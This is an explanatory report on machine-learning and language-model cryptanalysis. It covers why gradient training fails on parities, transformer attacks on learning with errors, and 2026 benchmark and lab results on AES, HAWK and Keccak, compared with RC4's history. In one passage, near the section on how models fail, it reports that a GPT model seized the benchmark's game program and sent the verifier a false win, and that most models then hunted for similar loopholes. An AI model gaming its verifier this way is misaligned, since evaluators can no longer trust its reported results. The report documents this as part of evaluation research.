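Theorists can prove more if they restrict how the learner uses its data. The standard example is the parity function, which gives the XOR of a secretly chosen subset of n input bits. There are 2ⁿ parity functions, one for each subset.

Two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs. Their XOR is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets, and it equals 1 for exactly half of all inputs, so the two parities agree half of the time even if their subsets differ by a single bit. A guess at the subset that is wrong about only one of 128 bits therefore predicts the parity no better than chance.

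In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced a model in which the learner can ask only for averages over examples, not see individual ones. It can ask, for instance, how often the label is 1 when the third input bit is 0, and it receives each answer with a small error. Kearns called such a question a statistical query. Many learning algorithms fit this model, but he proved that none of them can learn parities efficiently. His proof does not assume P ≠ NP or the security of any cipher.

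For n = 128, there are 2¹²⁸ parities. Each query is for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the input and its label. The answer is the sum of a term that is the same for every parity and the correlation between the secret parity and some function g with values between −1/2 and 1/2.

Because the parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular directions in space, and by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with them add up to at most 1/4. If answers can be off by τ, at most 1/(4τ²) parities have a correlation large enough to affect the answer. For all the others, the learner may receive the same number, which does not help tell them apart.

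With an error of τ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, each query rules out at most 1/(4τ²) = 2³⁸ parities, so ruling out half of the 2¹²⁸ parities takes at least 2⁸⁹ queries. More precise answers don't help much, because estimating an average to within τ takes up to about 1/(4τ²) examples. The learner therefore needs roughly one example for every parity it rules out, which is no better than trying the parities one by one.

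### The vanishing gradient signal

Neural networks normally learn in a similar way. At each step, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which describes how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The gradient is an average over examples, so it can reveal only a little about which parity produced the labels.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much. If someone picks one of the 2ᵈ parities of d bits at random, the variance of the gradient across the possible choices is at most

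G²/2ᵈ,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its weights. For d = 128 and G = 1, the gradients for different parities typically differ by at most 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Even if G² were a trillion, the difference would be only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so rounding errors would usually hide the signal.

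The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons, which is wide enough to represent every parity. But at around 30 input bits, training made no progress beyond random guessing in a reasonable time.

This is strong evidence about ordinary training, but it isn't a proof about every use of a neural network. The formal result assumes that the training algorithm receives gradients with a tiny arbitrary error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that a network can get around this limit and learn parities efficiently if it has a specially constructed starting state and the algorithm updates it after very small batches of examples. The starting state does not depend on the secret subset. Small batches preserve information about individual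 examples that averaging over a large batch removes.

The 2017 argument also depends on choosing the subset at random, because a learner that knows the subset in advance has nothing left to learn. But ordinary training can fail even when the subset is fixed. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for one fixed parity over sufficiently many bits, the expected gradient of a randomly initialised network with one hidden layer is exponentially small. This failure comes from the way people normally initialise and train networks, and the theory of statistical queries doesn't explain it.

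### What an algorithm that knows the structure can do

Parities are nevertheless easy to learn for an algorithm that treats the examples as equations. For an input of three bits, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ each be 1 if the corresponding bit belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it doesn't. If the input 110 has the label 1, then s₁ ⊕ s₂ = 1. If 011 also has the label 1 and 111 has the label 0, then s₂ ⊕ s₃ = 1 and s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ = 0. Combining the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1.

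This method, Gaussian elimination, works just as well for 128 bits. About 140 random examples are almost always enough, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second. A learner that can only use averages would need at least 2⁸⁹ queries at the precision assumed above.

A network's failure to learn a cipher is therefore weak evidence of security. If every ciphertext bit were a parity of many message bits, with the key determining which ones, ordinary networks would stay at 50 percent accuracy, but anyone with 140 known messages and their ciphertexts could break the cipher with school algebra. Real ciphers include nonlinear steps, such as the S-box in AES, partly to prevent this attack. But a full-strength cipher could have some other exploitable structure that gradient-based training would also miss.

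Elimination stops working when the labels are noisy. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a combination of 20 equations is right only 50.6 percent of the time, and elimination has to combine many more than 20. The best known algorithm for noisy parities, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), only slightly better than exponential. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) notes that several cryptographic constructions rely on the difficulty of learning noisy parities.

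The problem is much easier if the secret subset is small. Only 341,376 of the 2¹²⁸ parities of 128 bits use exactly three of them, and a computer can test each one against noisy data. The known algorithms for a subset of k bits take time n^(ck) for some constant c below 1, which is faster than trying every subset of that size.

### Networks that see only inputs and outputs

Experiments with ciphers show the same dependence on the number of relevant bits. In *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained to imitate a cipher under one fixed key without knowledge of its design. They treated each ciphertext bit as a separate function of the message bits. If that function looks random and depends on all n message bits, its known values don't help predict the others, so the network needs all 2ⁿ inputs to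 learn it.

They tested this on random functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. When only three of the bits mattered, the network needed about 35 training examples to predict the remaining outputs perfectly. When six mattered, it needed about 113, and when all seven did, it never predicted all the remaining outputs.

Irrelevant bits also make training harder, because the network must learn which ones to ignore. With 10 relevant bits and 30 irrelevant ones, a network trained in a single pass needed about 950,000 examples to exceed 95 percent accuracy. Bellini and colleagues estimated from tests with 4 to 10 relevant bits that the number of examples needed grows as 2²ᵐ, where m is the number of relevant bits.

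After two of the 10 rounds of AES-128, each output bit depends on 32 of the 128 input bits. By this estimate, a network would need 2⁶⁴ examples to predict one of those output bits with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers couldn't test that, so they built a smaller version of AES with a 48-bit block, in which each output bit depends on only 12 input bits after two rounds. A network trained on 2²⁴ (about 17 million) examples predicted one output bit with 99.6 percent accuracy.

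Their analysis also explains earlier results on DES. After one round, each output bit depends on at most seven input bits, which is why Xiao and colleagues could imitate that round almost perfectly. After two rounds, this is still true of half the output bits, while the others can depend on as many as 43 input bits. A network could therefore reach 75 percent accuracy by learning the simpler half and guessing the rest.

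The figure of 2⁶⁴ is a long extrapolation from functions with at most 10 relevant bits, and it applies only to a learner that ignores the cipher's design. Analysts used the design to derive the zero-sum property of four-round AES. That property can only be used to distinguish the cipher from random, not to imitate it, but it covers twice as many rounds with about four billion times less data. The claim that learning a full-strength cipher requires all 2ⁿ inputs again assumes that its output looks random.

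Yuan and colleagues based their nine-round Speck32/64 distinguisher on a theoretical analysis of what a learner can achieve when it looks for the kinds of pattern that cryptanalysts use. They represented many traditional distinguishers in a "conjunctive parity form", a rule that requires several parities to have particular values at once. For example, a test for a fixed difference between two ciphertexts has this form because each bit of the difference is the XOR of two ciphertext bits.

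They proved that, in their model of symmetric cryptanalysis, a learner can find any rule of this form in sub-exponential time. This is more optimistic than the black-box estimate because the learner searches a restricted class of rules instead of all possible functions. But sub-exponential time can still be far too long, and the theorem does not imply that a full-strength cipher has an exploitable rule of this form.

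### Transformers and learning with errors

The most ambitious attempts to learn a hidden linear rule from noisy data concern public-key cryptography. In a problem called learning with errors, the secret is a list s of n numbers. Each example consists of a random list a and the value

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q),

where e is a small random error and all sums wrap around at q. With q = 2, this is the noisy parity problem. A structured version of it protects ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging keys in a way that should resist quantum computers.

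In 2022, Emily Wenger, Mingjie Chen, François Charton and Kristin Lauter introduced SALSA, an attack that trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict b from a. If the network learns even part of the rule, the attacker can alter the numbers in a one at a time and see whether the prediction changes, which reveals where the secret is nonzero. SALSA worked for lists of up to 128 numbers, but only if the secret had at most four 1s and the rest were 0s. There are only about 11 million such secrets, so a computer could have tried them all.

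Later versions solved problems too large for such a search. In 2023, the PICANTE attack recovered secrets with up to 60 ones among 350 numbers, and VERDE extended this to 512 numbers and to some other kinds of small secret. A 2024 version reached 1,024 numbers, again with sparse secrets. These results matter for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data, because its designers have considered using sparse secrets to speed it up.

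Much of the progress came from classical mathematics. Before training, the attackers use lattice reduction, a standard cryptanalytic method, to combine examples into new ones with smaller numbers in a. If the secret is also small or sparse, the sum rarely wraps around at q, so b is close to an ordinary weighted sum that a network can learn. With a larger secret, the sum wraps around many times and b looks random.

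This fits another result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, which Ohad Shamir proved in 2016. It covers functions that apply a repeating pattern to a weighted sum, such as wrapping around at q. For smoothly distributed inputs, the gradient signal becomes exponentially small when there are many inputs and the vector of hidden weights has a large Euclidean length. A small or sparse secret keeps that length short, so the result no longer rules out learning.

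In 2024, Wenger and other researchers tested several attacks on problems the size of the smallest version of ML-KEM, where the secret has 512 numbers. SALSA and a statistical attack without a neural network both recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero numbers, in 28 to 36 hours. A real secret for that version has about 352 on average. Since the statistical attack did about as well, there is also little reason to think that SALSA needed its transformer.

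In 2026, the published transformer attacks still depended on sparse or small secrets and did not threaten ML-KEM with its standard secrets. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) concludes that ML-KEM resists known quantum attacks but needs careful implementation. The deep-learning successes it reports come from measurements of devices during encryption. In one case, a network extracted a 128-bit AES key from a single recording of a protected device's power consumption. Such an attack uses information leaked by the hardware, so it can succeed even if the cipher's output is indistinguishable from random data.

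## What have language models found by reasoning about cipher and hash designs?

A language model can read a cipher's specification, whereas a neural network trained on ciphertexts has to infer the cipher's structure from examples. In 2026, researchers used language models as agents, which can run programs and act on the results. The agents read a design's documentation and source code, proposed weaknesses, and wrote programs to test them, often on a weakened version of the design first. Mantin and Shamir had studied RC4's second output byte in a similar way.

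This approach avoids one limit of gradient-based training, because a language model that recognises parities can write a program that solves them as equations. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, SRTPI, a public-key encryption scheme from 2017 that cryptanalysts had already broken. Every bit of the decrypted message is a parity of ciphertext bits, sometimes flipped. All five language models in the paper's main tests broke the scheme.

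### A benchmark of 191 schemes

CryptanalysisBench, released in July 2026, contains 191 cryptographic schemes for language models to attack. They include block ciphers, hash functions, authenticated ciphers (which encrypt a message and also reveal tampering) and public-key schemes. Most were submitted to one of four NIST competitions, and nobody planted their weaknesses.

The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 schemes, nearly all without a published practical attack, and the models try to break each one at full strength and in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains AES, ChaCha and five other production ciphers, each with enough rounds that the best published attacks are too slow to run. AES has 7 of its 10 rounds and ChaCha has 7 of its 20.

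The model can send queries to a separate program that holds the secret key. The model must submit a script that, for example, recovers the key, forges a message or finds a collision, and a verifier runs the script again with fresh secrets. If the task is to tell two cases apart, the script must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing achieves about 0.13 percent of the time. Gohr's distinguisher for eight rounds of Speck is 51.4 percent accurate, and one that weak would almost always fail unless the script combined many ciphertext pairs in each trial.

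Fluri and colleagues gave each model two hours to develop an attack and the attack script another two hours to run. They counted a scheme as broken if the model succeeded in at least one of two attempts.

| Model | First tier, out of 49 | Second tier, full strength | Second tier, easiest version | Second tier, hardest weakened version | Second tier, any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 14.3% | 8.5% | 24 |
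| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 22.1% | 7.0% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 17.1% | 7.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 19.3% | 8.5% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 35.7% | 16.9% | 61 |

The models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, all of them unsuccessful candidates from NIST competitions, but no model broke a production cipher at full strength. They broke reduced-round AES with textbook methods, and Mythos 5 broke the hardest weakened version of Speck. Mythos 5's search for a key of four-round ChaCha did not finish in time, and neither did Opus 4.8's search on 18 rounds of Simon.

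The difficulty of breaking a cipher can rise steeply with each added round. The best published attacks on AES take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. A model that breaks five rounds within two hours may therefore be far from breaking seven.

### Flaws in the design and bugs in the code

Only two of the 14 full-strength breaks exploited a flaw in the design. Two more exploited gaps in a specification, and the other ten relied on bugs in the reference program. The program for the hash function Twister, for example, skipped parts of the message because of a pointer error.

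One of the two design flaws was in SpoC, an authenticated cipher from 2019. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found an attack that recovers its full 128-bit key after two queries. Earlier public attacks worked only on shortened versions or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant. The flaw is in how SpoC handles empty messages, not in the permutation at its core. Statistical tests on ordinary ciphertexts would not have revealed it, however much data they used.

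The other flaw was in the public-key scheme KINDI. Its designers had left out a standard protection to save time and published a proof that the scheme was secure without it. One step of that proof was wrong, and Mythos 5 used the error to recover the secret key.

In November 2026, the AI company MiniMax reported results on the same second tier with an unreleased model of its own. Two of them concern hash functions that designers had submitted to the SHA-3 competition in 2008:

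- **Blender-256:** Earlier models had exploited only errors in how the reference program handles 64-bit words. MiniMax's model found those errors too, but it also broke the design itself. It produced collisions for the full number of rounds in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on one processor core.
- **Waterfall-256:** Earlier attacks existed only on paper. The model found actual collisions in 0.045 seconds on one core, and did so for every digest length. In the July tests, Mythos 5 had broken only weakened versions.

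Both attacks take far fewer computations than the birthday bound, so they completely break collision resistance. But they provide little evidence about the security of SHA-256, because NIST dropped both candidates in the first round of its competition and cryptanalysts had little reason to study them afterwards.

MiniMax also lists more than a dozen previously unreported bugs in reference programs. Some of these programs skipped rounds that the specification requires. Such an error can mislead a search for statistical structure, because the program's output comes from a weaker cipher than the one specified.

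Fluri and colleagues used a language model to help weaken many of the designs by shortening them, and the changes sometimes introduced unintended flaws that broke the scheme. One shortened hash function, for instance, ignored the last part of every message. Each of the five models had eight or nine successful attacks that relied on such flaws, and these provide no evidence about the original designs.

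### Seven rounds of AES-128

AES-128 is the most closely studied cipher that a language model has helped to attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview sped up an earlier key-recovery attack on seven of the cipher's ten rounds. The model removed the need to guess among 256 possibilities at one stage. The new version is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how running time is measured.

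The attacker still needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under one key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages per second. The computation then takes about 2⁸⁹ operations. CryptanalysisBench lists an older seven-round attack that needs 2⁹⁹ operations but only 2⁹⁷ messages, so the new attack needs less computation but 256 times as much data.

The security margin of AES-128 is also unchanged at three rounds, because published attacks had already reached seven of the cipher's ten rounds. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, calls the attack a modest improvement on work from 2013. The post adds that nobody can run an attack of this size, so it isn't clear how much of the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail.

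Anthropic reports that the discovery took about a week and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. A researcher built the software in which the model proposed and tested ideas, chose seven-round AES as the target, and sent a few short messages of encouragement. When the model proposed switching to an easier cipher, the researcher told it not to. The researcher supplied no cryptographic ideas, so the human contribution was smaller than in Gohr's work on Speck.

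### Attacks that people can run

Other results cover a smaller share of the rounds but need little enough data and computation to carry out in practice. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a block cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ operations. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic has tested it on random keys, but some keys are harder to recover than others, and in July the company was still working out exactly how much data the attack needs.

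The same model found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a runner-up in the AES competition. It improved existing attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten.

In November, *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) described thirteen practical results on reduced versions of SHA-3 and on hash functions built from AES. One of the researchers is Xiaoyun Wang, who led the team that broke MD5 in 2004. Using the language models for all thirteen results cost less than $1,000, not counting the computing time for the attacks.

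The main result from language models is a collision after six rounds of a smaller version of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3. It solves a public challenge that had stood for 15 years, and anyone can check in milliseconds that the two messages collide. This version has an 800-bit state, a capacity of 160 bits and a 160-bit digest, so an attack that exploits no structure would take about 2⁸⁰ computations. The models also found collisions after 6 of the 24 rounds with the full 1,600-bit state, but again with a capacity of 160 bits, whereas the 256-bit version of SHA-3 has a capacity of 512 bits.

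Liu and colleagues also found a collision in a hash function made from seven-round AES-128 in 9.17 seconds on a laptop. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's attack on the same number of rounds, because no key is secret when AES serves as a hash function and the attacker can choose both messages freely. The collision therefore doesn't help anyone read encrypted traffic.

| Design | Rounds | Result | Best earlier attack | Cost of the new attack |
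|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | Key recovery | 200 to 800 times slower, for the same type of attack | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and about 2⁸⁹ operations |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | Key recovery | 2⁹⁸ message pairs and 2⁸⁶ operations | Fewer than 2³⁰ messages; under an hour |
| Serpent | 6 of 32 | Key recovery | More than 2⁷⁰ message pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical; exact figures not published in July |
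| Keccak, 800-bit state and 160-bit capacity | 6 of 22 | Collision | None published for this challenge | Practical |
| Hash function made from AES-128 | 7 of 10 | Collision | Not practical | 9.17 seconds on a laptop |

None of these attacks reaches the full number of rounds, but they show that models can contribute to attacks on reduced versions of well-studied designs as well as on forgotten competition entries.

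### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's other main result in July affected a complete scheme, HAWK, which is used for digital signatures and is not a cipher or hash function. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review at NIST. HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Exploiting it halves the effective key length.

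For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for cryptanalysts, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) puts the expected running time at about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. For the larger HAWK-512, *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that the estimate fell from about 2¹⁵⁰ elementary operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸. An attack of that size is still infeasible, but doubling the key length to compensate would remove much of HAWK's advantage over its competitors. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme from the NIST process on July 29, one day after the attack became public.

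The model took about 60 hours, again at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mainly helped with organisation and software. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The HAWK attack is only indirectly relevant to symmetric designs, because it used the lattice structure that makes HAWK's signatures possible, and ciphers such as AES have no comparable lattice. The result is still evidence of the models' ability, because two years of expert review had missed the weakness even though the attack required only well-known tools, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*.

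### How the models fail

Liu and colleagues describe two opposite failures. A model may drop an approach because an earlier paper described it as unworkable, even if the obstacle applies to only one version of it. A model may also write a long, plausible derivation with a subtle mistake, such as miscounting the variables that the attacker can choose freely.

Anthropic's model at first reported finding nothing in AES, explaining that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". It made progress only after the researcher told it that models tend to give up too early. A model's failure to find a flaw may therefore reflect the cipher's reputation in its training data.

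In the first tier of CryptanalysisBench, the models usually identified the right weakness but often ran out of time before they had a working attack. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 first-tier schemes instead of 42, and its second-tier total rose from 61 to 75. In most of the new successes, it had already found the weakness during the two-hour run. The extra full-strength breaks came mostly from bugs in the code, so more time did not enable it to break sound designs.

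The models may have solved some first-tier problems from memory, since the attacks on those schemes are public. To test this, the researchers included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data cut-off. That attack can recover a secret from 11 outputs of the scheme's core function, all computed from that secret. Two of the six models tested on AIMer succeeded with 25 outputs, using a simpler method, but none succeeded with 15 or 11. None rediscovered the published method, even with enough data for it to work easily.

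A model may also win without cryptanalysis. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took control of the program that ran the game and sent the verifier a false report of a win, which the verifier accepted. When models faced full-strength schemes that they judged secure, most spent their remaining time looking for similar loopholes.

Anyone can check a working attack by running it against a fresh key, but a theoretical attack is much harder to check. Two researchers at Anthropic, who were not cryptographers, spent nearly a month checking the AES attack that the model had developed in about a week. To make checking easier, Liu and colleagues have the model first attack a version of the design small enough to break in practice, check the result with a separate short program, and then gradually add rounds. Success on the small version supports the reasoning behind a larger attack,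 but each added round can still invalidate it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, public-key algorithms that should resist quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", as quoted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026). The article's headline makes a stronger claim than the quotation.

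*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a joint statement by the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use, but still asked industry to upgrade quickly.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in particular programs, and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

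The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much computation or data an attack would need.

The joint statement describes the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to work that Anthropic published earlier that week on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. That work produced no practical attack, but Otto reports that it left the company "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

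Neither the companies' statement nor Otto's account of the NSA advisory mentions AES or SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256. The clearest official position on these designs predates the disclosures. In conference slides from March 2026, Stern (2026) listed AES-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512 in the suite of algorithms that the NSA approves for national security systems, with no major revisions expected. Otto reports that new purchases for these systems must meet the suite's requirements from January 1, 2027.

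The advice also gives no sign of a problem with AES or SHA-2. The post-quantum standards replace public-key algorithms and leave AES in place. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, can use SHA-256 internally, so a practical way to find SHA-256 preimages would probably affect it. These are inferences from what the companies and agencies recommend, not official assurances that AES and SHA-2 are unaffected.

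The NSA advises organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise the systems that manage keys and certificates, and identify equipment they cannot update. It also advises them to move to TLS 1.3 with approved settings. The work is urgent partly because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

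Press reports in November alleged an attack on RSA with 2,048-bit keys, but *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated one. Late that month, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such claims and advise on disclosure.

Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards can hinder independent testing, and they prevented Fluri and colleagues from evaluating GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 on CryptanalysisBench.

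## What does the RC4 history suggest about the ciphers and hash functions in use today?

RC4 had its largest bias from 1987, but its users had little warning of it until 2001. AES and SHA-256 could likewise have undiscovered biases, even though official advice in December 2026 gave no sign of problems with either.

### The case for worry

The bias in RC4's second byte can be detected with about 200 keystreams, yet analysts missed it through seven years of public study. In 2013, Sarkar and colleagues listed 16 short-term biases and families of biases, 13 of which were found in 2011 or later, at least 17 years after the design became public. They still described the cipher as "not yet broken", but two years later Vanhoef and Piessens used its biases to decrypt a cookie.

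RC4 was widely used during the seven years in which a bias detectable with 200 samples went unnoticed. It would have been wrong to argue in 2000 that RC4 must be sound because experts had studied it for years, and people make the same argument for AES today. A bias that takes 2⁵⁰ samples to detect could go unnoticed for much longer.

### What made RC4 unusual

RC4 swaps at most two of its 256 table entries for each byte of output, so an average entry moves about twice while the cipher produces 256 bytes. ChaCha20 works on 16 words of 32 bits, and each word changes 40 times before the cipher outputs a 64-byte block. Mantin's repeated pairs arise because small coincidences in RC4's table can last from one output byte to the next, whereas in ChaCha20 such coincidences would have to last through all 20 rounds.

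RC4 also mixes its key into the table only once, and not very well. ChaCha20 has no separate set-up phase and instead puts the key, a counter and a public starting value through all 20 rounds for every block. A bias in the first byte of a block would probably recur in every block, so a tester could collect billions of samples under a single key, whereas testers studying RC4's second byte needed a new key for each sample.

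Another difference is that RC4 has no rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions of AES with five rounds, then six, then seven, which can warn them long before an attack reaches the full cipher. They had no such warning for RC4, although some studied versions with smaller tables. Users also couldn't add rounds to counter the biases. They could only discard the start of the keystream, which left the long-term biases in place.

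RC4's design was secret until it leaked in 1994, while AES and SHA-3 came out of public competitions in which rival teams had an incentive to attack each other's entries. SHA-256 is a partial exception, because the NSA designed it and NIST published it in 2001 as a draft standard that didn't explain the design choices. Secrecy only partly explains why RC4's second-byte bias went unnoticed, though, since it took as long to find after the leak as the design had been secret before it.

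These differences are good reasons to expect that any biases in modern designs are much smaller than RC4's. They are weaker reasons to expect that experts would find such a bias quickly. Analysts overlooked the bias in RC4's second byte because they were counting the wrong thing, and they could make the same mistake with any cipher.

### RC4's relatives

Three later ciphers kept RC4's slowly changing table but used it differently, so they help to show whether the fault lay in RC4 alone.

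Souradyuti Paul and Bart Preneel proposed RC4A in 2004. Its second table removes many of RC4's biases, but not Mantin's repeated pairs. VMPC, which Bartosz Żółtak published the same year, finds each output byte through a chain of three table look-ups. In 2005 Alexander Maximov showed how to distinguish VMPC's output from random data with about 2⁵⁴ bytes.

Spritz, which Rivest and Jacob Schuldt presented in 2014, is the most informative case. They knew the RC4 literature and used computer simulations to search for biases and choose among update rules. Their statistical tests suggested that a distinguisher would need about 2^81 bytes. Two years later, Subhadeep Banik and Takanori Isobe described one that needs 2^60.8 bytes from a single key, about a millionth as many.

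| Cipher | Year of design | Change from RC4 | Data for a published distinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC4 | 1987 | – | 2²⁶ bytes |
| RC4A | 2004 | Two tables | Similar to RC4 |
| VMPC | 2004 | Chain of three look-ups | 2⁵⁴ bytes |
| Spritz | 2014 | New update and output rules | 2^(60.8) bytes |

All four ciphers have detectable biases, so part of the weakness seems to come from the design they share. But distinguishing Spritz's output from random data takes about 30 billion times as much keystream as it does for RC4, so RC4's particular rules made the problem far worse. For Spritz, that is about two exabytes under one key, which nobody is likely to produce.

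If breaks in similar designs count as evidence, SHA-256 is more worrying than AES or ChaCha20. MD5 and SHA-1 have a similar structure to SHA-256, and cryptanalysts have produced collisions in both. However, SHA-256 expands its message blocks in a more complicated way, which makes it harder for an attacker to control how differences spread. Neither AES nor ChaCha20 has a prominent close relative that has been broken to a comparable degree.

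### How far published attacks reach

The table separates practical attacks from theoretical ones. An attack counts as theoretical if it takes at most a tenth as many operations as a generic search, even if nobody could ever run it.

| Design | Full rounds | Practical attack | Theoretical attack | Rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 6: key recovery, about 2⁴⁰ steps | 7: key recovery, about 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 3 |
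| ChaCha20 | 20 | 5: key recovery, about 2¹⁶ operations | 7: key recovery, 2¹⁴⁸ operations and 2¹²⁶ blocks | 13 |
| SHA-256 | 64 | 31: collision | 42: preimage, about 2²⁴⁸ operations | 22 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 5: collision | 6: collision in the SHAKE128 version, about 2¹²⁴ operations | 18 |

*Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2020) gives the practical figures for ChaCha20 and SHA-3. Aumasson's follow-up, *6 years after too much crypto*, gives the theoretical figure for ChaCha20 as of November 2025. The SHA-256 collision dates from 2024 and the preimage attack from 2010. Attacks on versions of SHA-3 with 512-bit digests cover slightly more rounds, but they take around 2⁵⁰⁰ operations.

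None of the 2026 language-model results described in the previous section increases the number of rounds attacked in any of these rows. The models made the seven-round attack on AES faster. Their six-round Keccak collisions are for versions with a capacity of only 160 bits, and Aumasson had already listed a practical attack on one such version in 2020.

The table leaves out attacks that barely improve on trying every possibility. One covers all ten rounds of AES-128 and takes 2^126.18 operations instead of 2^128. Aumasson argues that in practice it takes more resources than an ordinary key search. A similar preimage attack covers 45 rounds of SHA-256 and saves less than half the work.

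The line between practical and theoretical attacks isn't always clear. An attack on six rounds of ChaCha takes 2⁵⁷ operations, which Aumasson considers feasible, but it needs about 2⁶¹ bytes of output, or two exbibytes. He writes that this is more than all the large cloud companies store together. That must be an exaggeration, because by the estimate in his 2020 paper, the hard drives sold in 2016 alone could hold 2,000 times as much. The main obstacle is getting a victim to produce that much data under one key, which would take about 58 years at 10 gigabits per second.

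Practical attacks work on the full RC4 cipher, so it has no security margin. Published attacks on the modern designs stop short of the full number of rounds, leaving a margin of about a third of the rounds in AES-128 and SHA-256, two thirds in ChaCha20 and three quarters in SHA-3.

### Do modern designs have too many rounds?

Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE2, thinks these margins are larger than necessary. Designers choose a cautious number of rounds, and standards bodies don't lower it even when researchers find no serious weakness after years of analysis. In *Too Much Crypto* he proposed 9 rounds for AES-128, 8 for ChaCha and 10 for SHA-3. The changes would make ChaCha and SHA-3 about 2.5 times faster.

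He argues that many published attacks don't affect real security. He imagines an attack that uses 2¹⁰⁰ chosen messages and 2⁸⁰ operations to distinguish AES from a random permutation with 50.1 percent accuracy. Academic cryptographers would call AES broken, but nobody could use the attack to read a message. He also regards an attack on a reduced-round version as good news for the designer, because it shows that skilled people tried to break the full version and failed. He worries more about an algorithm with no published attacks, since it may have had too little attention.

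The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view in 2009. He argued that a designer should use two or three times as many rounds as anyone can break, and suggested 16 rounds for AES-128.

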